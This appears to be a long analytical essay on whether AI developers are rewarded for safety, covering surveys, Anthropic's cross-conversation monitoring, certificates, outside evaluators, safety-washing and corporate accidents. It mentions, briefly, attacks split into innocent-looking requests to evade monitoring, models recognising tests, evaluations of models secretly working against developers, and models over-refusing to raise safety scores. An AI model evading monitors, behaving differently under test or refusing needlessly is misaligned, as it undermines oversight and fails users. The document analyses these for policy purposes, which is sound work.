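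Privacy provides the best evidence of the gap between what customers worry about and what they pay for, because firms have sold it to consumers for years. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better protection. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found the same mismatch between how sensitive people consider their conversations and what they do to protect them.

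Users may be indifferent, but they may also not know how their data is used, and Zou makes a fair case for the second explanation. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, and knowing was associated with about twice as large a difference as an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, and people who read privacy policies are probably also more likely to change their settings. But if ignorance is the larger problem, a careful firm can help by informing its users.

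A reputation for safety can only help a firm so much, because people take shortcuts when they choose AI tools. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) interviewed 21 users, and 14 of them said that popularity had shaped which tool they adopted. Ten of those 14 also took popularity as a sign that the tool protected them better. If this is common, the market leader gets a reputation for care just by being popular, while a smaller firm has to spend money to build one.

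Zou's figures on trust fit this pattern. Among people who had heard of an assistant but did not use it, the share who placed it among the three they trusted most was 60% for Google's Gemini, 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among Claude's own users, the share was 76%. Zou reads this as trust that grows with use, but people who already trusted Claude may have been the ones who signed up, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. In June 2026, some months after a dispute with the Pentagon had sent Claude up the download charts, Claude, whose developer talks most about safety, still had less trust among non-users than two bigger brands.

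Safety may also fail to decide purchases because every product looks safe. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several qualities in an AI model, then compared answers from up to four models at a time. Safety scored 80.5 out of 100 for importance, behind helpfulness, accuracy and fluency. When people explained why they picked their favourite answer, safety scored 72.1 and again ranked fourth of seven. Scores for most other qualities also fell, so the drop does not show that people were hypocritical about safety in particular.

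People scored their favourite answers 85.1 for safety, higher than for any other quality. This suggests that they took safety for granted and chose on other grounds, though that is partly a guess because they scored only their favourites. It would explain how customers can sincerely care about safety and still not pay for it, just as few airline passengers compare crash records before booking. A bad accident could change that by making one product look different from the rest.

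Customers can reward a safety property directly when they notice it in conversation, such as how much a chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them (sycophancy). *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) let people talk to a chatbot without telling them which version they had, then asked whether they wanted the same one for a later task. Some participants got the version they chose, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully. People slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a more flattering one. The paper interprets this as dislike of *extra* flattery, which suggests that companies already supply about as much as customers enjoy, though that may be more than is good for them.

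Researchers could test safety labels with real money in a similar way, which the label experiments described above did not do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a standard procedure in which each participant bids for the right to use an AI tool on a task that pays 50 cents if it succeeds. A computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant gets the tool and pays the price, not the bid. Participants therefore do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them. Someone who thinks it is worth 30 cents may end up paying 35 after bidding 40, or miss the chance to buy at 25 after bidding 20. If some participants bid for a tool with a safety certificate and others for the same tool without one, the difference between their bids would measure how much more of their own money people would pay for safety.

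### Business buyers and the 30-day rule

Companies employ staff to read contracts, but they seldom explain publicly why they chose one supplier over another, and when they do, it is often in the supplier's own announcement. Surveys of buyers by venture-capital firms that own stakes in AI developers have a similar weakness. The terms customers reject are better evidence. In 2026, some customers rejected Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule.

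The safety argument for the rule was sound. A careful attacker can split an attack into requests that each look innocent, and software that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the connection. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an example an OpenAI official gave reporters, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real case that Anthropic reported in September, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed out tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

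Even regulated companies that accept all this could be unable to buy. If a bank lets a new supplier store its data, it must notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules on auditing sensitive material. Only people with the right clearance may see some of that material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models. Then in August OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across conversations without OpenAI keeping customers' data.

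A member of Anthropic's technical staff said the next day that Anthropic had been working with customers on much the same thing, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. In September, Anthropic announced its version, which leaves the logs with the customer. Eight members of a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks helped decide who holds the data and when a human may look at it. When the software flags something, the customer's own staff investigate. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers had objected only to who did the reviewing.

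Anthropic weakened its safeguards to win these customers back. Until the new system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. As a result, some of its largest customers were using its most capable public models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called essential in August. The new system did not enter public beta until late November.

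The finished system also changes who benefits. Under the old rule, the buyer bore the inconvenience, while much of the protection went to strangers whom an attacker might target. Now the buyer learns when someone has stolen its passwords or when one of its own AI agents has started breaking into databases, a service a security department would want anyway. Strangers probably get less protection than before. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer decides how to respond to an alert because Anthropic cannot open the conversations behind it. This works well when a thief has broken into the customer's account, but less well when the customer is misusing the model.

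Anthropic gives the system away, so the redesign earned no premium directly, but it made some sales possible. One firm that Anthropic quotes says the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its work that had been closed to AI before. Similarly, the consumer survey found that trust affected whether people would pay but had little effect on how much. A safety practice that makes sales possible can be very valuable to a developer, but only if, unlike the first version of this system, it does not hinder buyers.

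Anthropic's account is slanted, since it chose which customers to quote. Neither Anthropic nor Metz gives a figure for the sales lost because of the old rule. The customers who shaped the new rule are also unusual, since they include a quarter of the hundred largest American companies and every American bank that regulators consider important to the world's financial system. Firms of that size already have security teams to review alerts, while a small company that wants the same privacy will have to find someone to do it.

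## How outsiders can tell a careful firm from one that says it is careful

The American banks that helped Anthropic redesign its data rules employ people who can read the design of a safeguard and find its flaws. Few other outsiders can do this. An insurer or a job applicant has to judge a developer by what it shows the public, such as a published policy, a certificate or a favorable review. A careless developer would like to show the same things, and if it can easily do so, they don't help outsiders spot a firm that skimps on safety.

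### Why a signal has to be expensive to fake

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an action can reveal a quality that outsiders can't see directly. Suppose a degree teaches nothing that an employer needs. Employers can still sensibly pay graduates more if able people find the degree easy and less able people find it so hard that the higher wage isn't worth the effort. Economists call such an action a costly signal, but it works only if it is harder or more expensive for people who lack the quality than for those who have it.

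Suppose a safety certificate would bring a developer $10 million in extra profit. A careful developer has already done most of the testing the auditors want, so certification costs it $4 million and it comes out $6 million ahead. A careless developer would have to spend $14 million on the tests it skipped, and would lose $4 million. Only the careful developer applies, so buyers are right to trust the certificate.

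If the certificate's value rose to $20 million, the careless developer would find the missing tests worth doing. It would then be careful too, which would benefit others, but the first developer would no longer stand out.

The arrangement fails if the careless developer can satisfy the auditors with $6 million of paperwork, because it then applies too and buyers can't tell it from a careful one. It can still work if auditors sometimes detect the fakes. If passing would earn the careless developer $10 million before the $6 million spent on applying, faking is no longer profitable once auditors reject at least 40% of fakes. If they also announce each rejection, and the bad publicity costs the firm another $10 million, they need to reject only 20%.

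Publishing failures also lowers the careful developer's expected gain. If bad luck makes it fail one time in ten, its expected gain is $5 million when failures stay private and $4 million when they are published. Whether developers let outsiders publish bad results is therefore a good test of how much an evaluation is worth.

### What firms write about themselves

A safety framework is easy to publish, and a careless firm can copy a careful firm's wording. The framework becomes a burden only if the developer later has to keep a promise that goes against its interests. Anthropic's current framework, adopted in February 2026 when the company dropped its promise to halt work unilaterally, contains less that could become such a burden. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, so readers should treat the framework as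 a plan rather than a set of commitments. In thezvi's view, the most important parts are a regular risk report, a published roadmap, and a chance for senior leaders and the board to veto big advances.

Outsiders can learn more from the reports that developers publish about their models, because these contain test results. But the developer usually chooses the tests. Anthropic itself warned in late 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [test] behind it", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change when a tester uses multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones, or reorders the answers. A developer could also raise its score on many tests by making its model refuse more often. A model that refuses to discuss suicide, for example, would look safe on such a test but fail a person who needed help.

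A firm's admissions about its own weaknesses are better evidence of care than its scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the 186 pages, picks out two other admissions. Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A developer that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to publish this. But during those eleven months, Anthropic's readers were trusting a safeguard that was weaker than the company believed.

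Developers can also train towards the tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects by simulating a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six AI developers, an organisation that publishes test scores, news media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the institutions' decisions in some runs, and simple rules do in others. Each developer's product has a true level of ability in six areas, one of which is safety. Each test weights the areas differently, and developers guess the weights from changes in their scores and spend their training budgets accordingly. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the product's true levels in the areas they need.

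The simulated tests resemble real ones from around 2023 and give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justify. Late in a run, once organisations make up more of the market, the tests give safety too little weight. A developer that chases scores therefore invests in a different mix of qualities from the one its customers need. Dave and colleagues measured how far each score exceeded the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the test matched best. They compared published tests with tests whose questions and weights the evaluator kept secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on how the secret weights redistributed credit.

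Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and their assumptions partly create the gap, so the result is not a measurement of the real market. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that secret test questions are enough. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from preparing for them, but the developer is still rewarded for whatever the test covers.

### Certificates and grades

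ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. An independent auditor checks the organisation against the standard and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a lighter check each year. The organisation picks and pays the auditor, and decides which of its products and departments the certificate covers.

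A buyer can infer from the certificate that the firm has procedures and records of following them. The auditor does not test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a certified firm can still decide to release a model that would. A large, careless company that is good at paperwork probably pays little more for the certificate than a careful company does. By early 2025 both Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had the certificate, so it is more useful for ruling out firms without procedures than for ranking the leaders.

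Thorough records might also benefit a careful AI developer even if none of its customers reads them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary standards already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not merely what was usual. For example, a tugboat operator lost a case in 1932 for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The radio would have cost much less than the lost cargo. The paper also cites research on nuclear power to argue that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how they govern themselves and not by whether they meet the legal minimum.

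A public rating avoids the problem of a firm paying its own examiner. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, pays for its own AI Safety Index. It collects evidence on each developer, much of it published by the companies, and outside reviewers grade the developers in six areas. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again received the highest overall grade and led in five areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

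The three developers that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last even though the European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places, so a buyer can't safely infer a developer's habits from its home country's laws.

The reviewers credited Anthropic partly for its transparency. That is reasonable, since they can't grade what they can't see, but it means that a developer can improve its ranking by publishing more without testing more, and that a careful developer that says little will rank low. The index also ranks developers against one another, so buyers can't assume that the top one is safe enough. Its safety may still be inadequate, a problem the institute calls global.

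### When few buyers understand the certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) shows that the market can fail even if auditors never make mistakes and nobody can fake a certificate. A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair. In the paper's model, two firms each choose between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. A firm that chooses the reliable model can buy an honest certificate, and a more thorough certificate costs more and reaches more users. The firms then compete on price. Some users recognise the extra reliability, and the rest see only the price and the delay.

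This example puts illustrative values through Zhang and colleagues' formulas. If both firms sell the ordinary model, each earns $5 per user in the market. The reliable model would save each of its users $10 in errors, but it costs $2 more per user to run, and its slowness makes it worth $1 less to each user. Only one user in five can recognise the reliability without help.

The best certificate the reliable firm can buy raises that share to 37% and costs 29 cents per user in the market. The average user then sees $3.70 of extra value, slightly more than the $3 of extra cost and delay, and the firm earns $5.24 instead of $5. Paying for the certificate leaves it with $4.95, so it would have done better to stay with the ordinary model, even before counting the cost of developing the reliable one.

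Yet every user of the reliable model would gain, including those who never understood the certificate. If one firm sold it, the total benefit would be about $3.40 per user in the market. If developing it costs between about 23 cents and $3.40 per user, the only stable outcome is that both firms sell the ordinary model, and users lose a product that would have been worth building. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If it costs less than 23 cents, there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms upgrade and one where neither does.

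Firms have more reason to upgrade when more users can recognise reliability. If three users in five recognised it from the start, the first firm to upgrade would profit as long as development cost less than about $1.40 per user. Liability also encourages upgrading, even if users get no better at recognising reliability. If legal claims over errors cost the seller of the ordinary model an extra $2 per user, upgrading would be profitable up to a development cost of about 65 cents per user, even with the original one user in five.

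The model leaves out reputation because the firms meet only once, and it deals with errors that hurt the user. Harm to people other than the user would make the trap worse, because even a user who fully understood the certificate might not care. Large business customers probably understand certificates almost fully, so a developer selling mainly to them may have a better chance of being paid for care than one selling chatbot subscriptions. Zhang and colleagues also find that firms stop buying certificates once both have upgraded, because a certificate can no longer increase either firm's sales.

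### Letting evaluators inside

An evaluator with access to unreleased models and internal records can check claims that no certificate covers. Until the autumn of 2026, however, developers had final approval over what such evaluators could publish. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust in the company's safeguards as one aim of outside testing, but readers have less reason to trust those safeguards when the company's lawyers approve the text.

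In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Their companies also signed a White House accord that committed them to independent assessment. Anthropic set out its terms with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

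*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is its agreement with Apollo, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
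|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer |
| Company veto over findings | None | None, but OpenAI must confirm what staff say in conversation unless Apollo can prove it independently |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
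| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | May question it publicly without revealing the content | May explain how it affects the conclusions |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |

In practice, firms differ most in their rules on outsiders talking to staff. An employee who knows that a team skipped a test is the best source an outsider could have. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic's leaders encouraged employees to work with METR directly. At OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees whom the company has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve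 OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can publish the refusal but not the claim.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

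OpenAI's other three agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, which OpenAI says covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

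Anthropic looks better in this comparison partly because the table uses its most generous agreement with evaluators. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest still need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Evaluators' funding is a separate weakness. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public funds. But Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting company, to embed evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes part of its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial reason to want the models to be safe enough to sell. In *Anthropic is funding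 its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

Even an unpaid evaluator can be too close to the firm. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but the objection about revocation still applies because no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

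### A review that Anthropic did not enjoy

METR's record since then is the best evidence on whether it is too friendly. On October 20 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

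The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable of catastrophic damage and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. A careless developer with equally limited models would have received the same verdict, so that part of the review does little to show that Anthropic is careful. The reviewers' assessment of its evidence and monitoring could have shown this, but it was unfavorable.

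METR began this review before the October terms, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic didn't do so, and it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. In terms of the certificate example, Anthropic had accepted the version in which failures become public, and then partly failed. Because the unfavorable findings were published, readers had reason to believe the review's "low", which they would have discounted if Anthropic had allowed only the favorable ones.

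METR had greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said in its report on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Because METR can't show readers all of its evidence, they have to trust it much as they used to have to trust Anthropic.

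### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a firm as safer than its practices warrant. Critics often infer it from a company's ambition, but this is weak evidence because a firm can grow fast and still be careful. A broken promise is much better evidence because anyone can compare what the firm wrote with what it did.

In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale before its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, the framework no longer contained that promise, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current framework did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. That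 framework lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the original had promised. Anthropic had disclosed the removal in a marked-up document linked from its main page of past versions, but not on the page itself, so few people would find it.

The charge against OpenAI is that Altman publicly promised outside auditors access like an employee's, but the November agreements gave them less. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left the company, described colleagues haggling with auditors over small improvements in access after that promise. He is one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, so he may hold a grievance. But the November terms support his complaint. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be true, since the accord asked for less than Altman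 had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety culture in the same week, so even a careless firm in its position would have had reasons to sign.

People who wrote the safety documents have made similar complaints. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of the reports that OpenAI published with its major models, resigned in 2026 saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His complaint was about the culture behind the reports, which readers can't see even when a report is accurate.

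Amodei gave his fullest answer in October 2026, in an exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin that thezvi describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed conduct that seemed at odds with Anthropic's image, including its retreat from promises to stop work unilaterally and a draft bill that would have overridden much state AI law. Amodei replied with a list of decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, and conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

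Some items on Amodei's list are better signals than others. Delaying Mythos used up much of a lead over rivals, and strict biological filters annoy paying customers, so a developer that only wanted to look safe would probably have skipped both. Supporting California's SB 53 required little of a company that already did most of what the law requires. Publishing long reports is also easy, unless they contain bad news, as they did in August.

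It is hard to catch a developer breaking its word if it promises nothing specific. Calvin and Obsolete could make their case against Anthropic because it had made detailed written promises, and a rival's lawyers may have concluded that their client should avoid making them.

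## Whether a good safety record protects a firm after an accident

A careful developer can run every test it promised and still release a model that someone uses to break into a hospital's computers. The public then has to decide whether the firm was careless or unlucky, and must judge mostly by its past conduct. Researchers disagree about whether a good safety record helps the firm then, and both sides have data.

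### Goodwill and raised expectations

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, argued that a company earns goodwill by spending money on social causes, and that this goodwill leads people to judge its failures more kindly and punish it less. The spending would then work like insurance, with the benefit coming only when something goes wrong. They tested this on 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. For each one they ran an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its expected path after an announcement.

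One study found that activities aimed at society at large gave firms insurance-like protection, while those aimed at trading partners gave none. If the same holds for AI, filters that stop strangers from getting help with a pathogen could reduce the damage from a scandal, even though customers have little reason to pay for them. People may see such precautions as better evidence of good character because the firm gains little from them directly. The analogy is loose, however, because activities aimed at society also include charity, and giving money to a museum is very different from testing a model.

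A good reputation may instead hurt a firm after an accident, because people expect more of the firm and are more surprised when it fails. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than others. The penalty was smaller for carmakers with few equally reputed rivals and for those with a focused identity as specialists.

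The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different events. A lawsuit leaves room for doubt about what a company knew and intended, and goodwill can lead people to give it the benefit of that doubt. In a recall, the maker accepts that the product is defective, so buyers have less room to do so. A reputation for AI safety rests on beliefs about both the developer's motives and its product, so an accident could bring out either reaction. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, add that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect to its maker's.

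Individual cases can support either side. *Well Known or Well Liked?*, a study of reputation at the onset of a crisis, mentions that Tesla's shares fell by about 30% after a video showed one of its cars on fire, then reached new highs within months. It also cites Volkswagen as a reputable firm that suffered badly.

### How much trust an accident destroys

A calculation shows why both sides could be right. Suppose people think a firm is 90% likely to be careful, and the average careless firm has five times as many accidents as the average careful one. Among 100 firms with this reputation, 90 are careful and 10 are careless. The careful firms will have 90 accidents for every 50 among the careless ones, so after an accident the chance that the firm is careful is 90 out of 140, or 64%.

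| Belief that the firm is careful, before | After one accident | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 50% | 17% | 33 |
| 70% | 32% | 38 |
| 90% | 64% | 26 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 |

After an accident, a firm that people already distrust has little trust to lose, and a firm that they trust almost completely keeps nearly all of that trust. Firms with a good but unproven reputation lose the most. A firm that starts at 70% trust loses more than one that starts at 50%, but it still ends up with almost twice as much. A study that measured only the size of the fall would make the better reputation look like a disadvantage.

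A good safety record protects a firm much less if the firm lies about the accident. If a careless firm is also twenty times as likely as a careful one to mislead regulators afterwards, the estimated probability that a firm is careful falls from 90% before the accident to 8% once it has misled them.

Stronger protection would not necessarily make AI safer. In Klein and Leffler's account, the fear of losing future sales keeps a firm honest. If goodwill always softened those losses, a developer could earn it in its early years and then skimp on safety. The heavier penalties that Rhee and Haunschild found for trusted carmakers give those firms a stronger reason to prevent defects.

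### Boeing, Cruise and Waymo

Boeing had one of the strongest reputations for safety of any company before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. The table shows how many airliners Boeing and its main rival delivered.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share of the two |
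|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

Boeing had not regained its old share seven years after the first crash. But these figures mostly reflect what regulators allowed and what Boeing could build, and are little guide to how airlines felt. Boeing could not deliver grounded aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, after which the American regulator capped production, and a strike later that year made things worse. Most airlines that wanted to leave could only turn to Airbus, which had sold its production years ahead. This fits Rhee and Haunschild's finding that a firm with few equally reputed rivals suffers less. AI customers can usually switch suppliers much faster, so a developer should not expect them to be as patient.

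In 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator about the MAX's flight-control software.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its whole business after an accident in October 2023. In July of that year, it had bought full-page newspaper advertisements that called humans terrible drivers. In the accident, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

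Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country. It also recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). The chief executive resigned, and a year later Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

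The fines came to about $2 million, which was small compared with the loss of the business. General Motors blamed that loss on the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the accident was probably not the only cause. Still, a human driver in another car had started the accident, and regulators might have forgiven the software fault if Cruise had given them an immediate and complete account. By leaving out the dragging, Cruise gave them a reason to doubt everything else it had told them.

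Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash data. It found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

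Waymo's cars still went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California restricted them on freeways, where they had failed, but it had taken every driverless Cruise car off the road. The difference in harm may explain the milder treatment. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, whereas Cruise's car had badly injured someone, so regulators might have treated an unknown company just as mildly in Waymo's place. Published crash data do give a regulator evidence to weigh against recent failures, but a serious injury that was clearly the fault of a Waymo car would be a harder test of whether the company's record protects it.

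### Paying for another firm's scandal

A careful firm can also suffer from an accident it had no part in. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal to measure how one firm's misconduct affects the reputation of others. They compared changes in different carmakers' sales over time and estimated how much buyers valued each car. The scandal lowered buyers' valuation of vehicles from the other German manufacturers by an average of $2,057 and cut their annual sales by 34.6%.

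Those buyers seem to have treated German engineering as a single reputation, although as far as they knew, BMW and Mercedes-Benz had not cheated them. They may also have suspected, more reasonably, that other German firms were doing the same thing. Mercedes-Benz's owner agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over its own diesel emissions. When buyers suspect that firms share a bad practice, a firm can escape the spillover only by showing that its own practices differ.

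If buyers judge AI developers by country, an accident at a careless American developer could damage a careful one's sales in Europe or Asia, and a Chinese developer would gain whatever its own safety standards. The careful firm's reputation protects it only if foreign buyers can tell it apart from other American firms. It therefore has a reason to want its domestic rivals to be careful too. Firms in other industries have set up joint safety programmes after disasters for the same reason.

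### What share prices reveal

Event studies provide little evidence on how much AI accidents cost firms, though they should be able to settle the question because investors have money at stake and react within days. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reported a much larger loss, averaging 21.04% in the short term, and a loss of 0.13% over three days for the financial industry as a whole.

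The 21% figure is an average for five American firms, so one company in serious trouble could account for most of it. The firms with incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others. Weak firms may have more incidents, or investors may react more strongly to bad news about a firm that is already struggling. The small loss for the wider industry is more believable, though it would be hard to notice on an ordinary trading day.

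Cyberattacks have been studied for much longer, and the research shows how an effect that looks solid can disappear. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) collected news of attacks on 119 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022 and measured returns over three days. Shares fell by an average of 0.89% relative to their expected path, for a total loss of $277 billion in market value. The result is highly significant under the usual statistical test.

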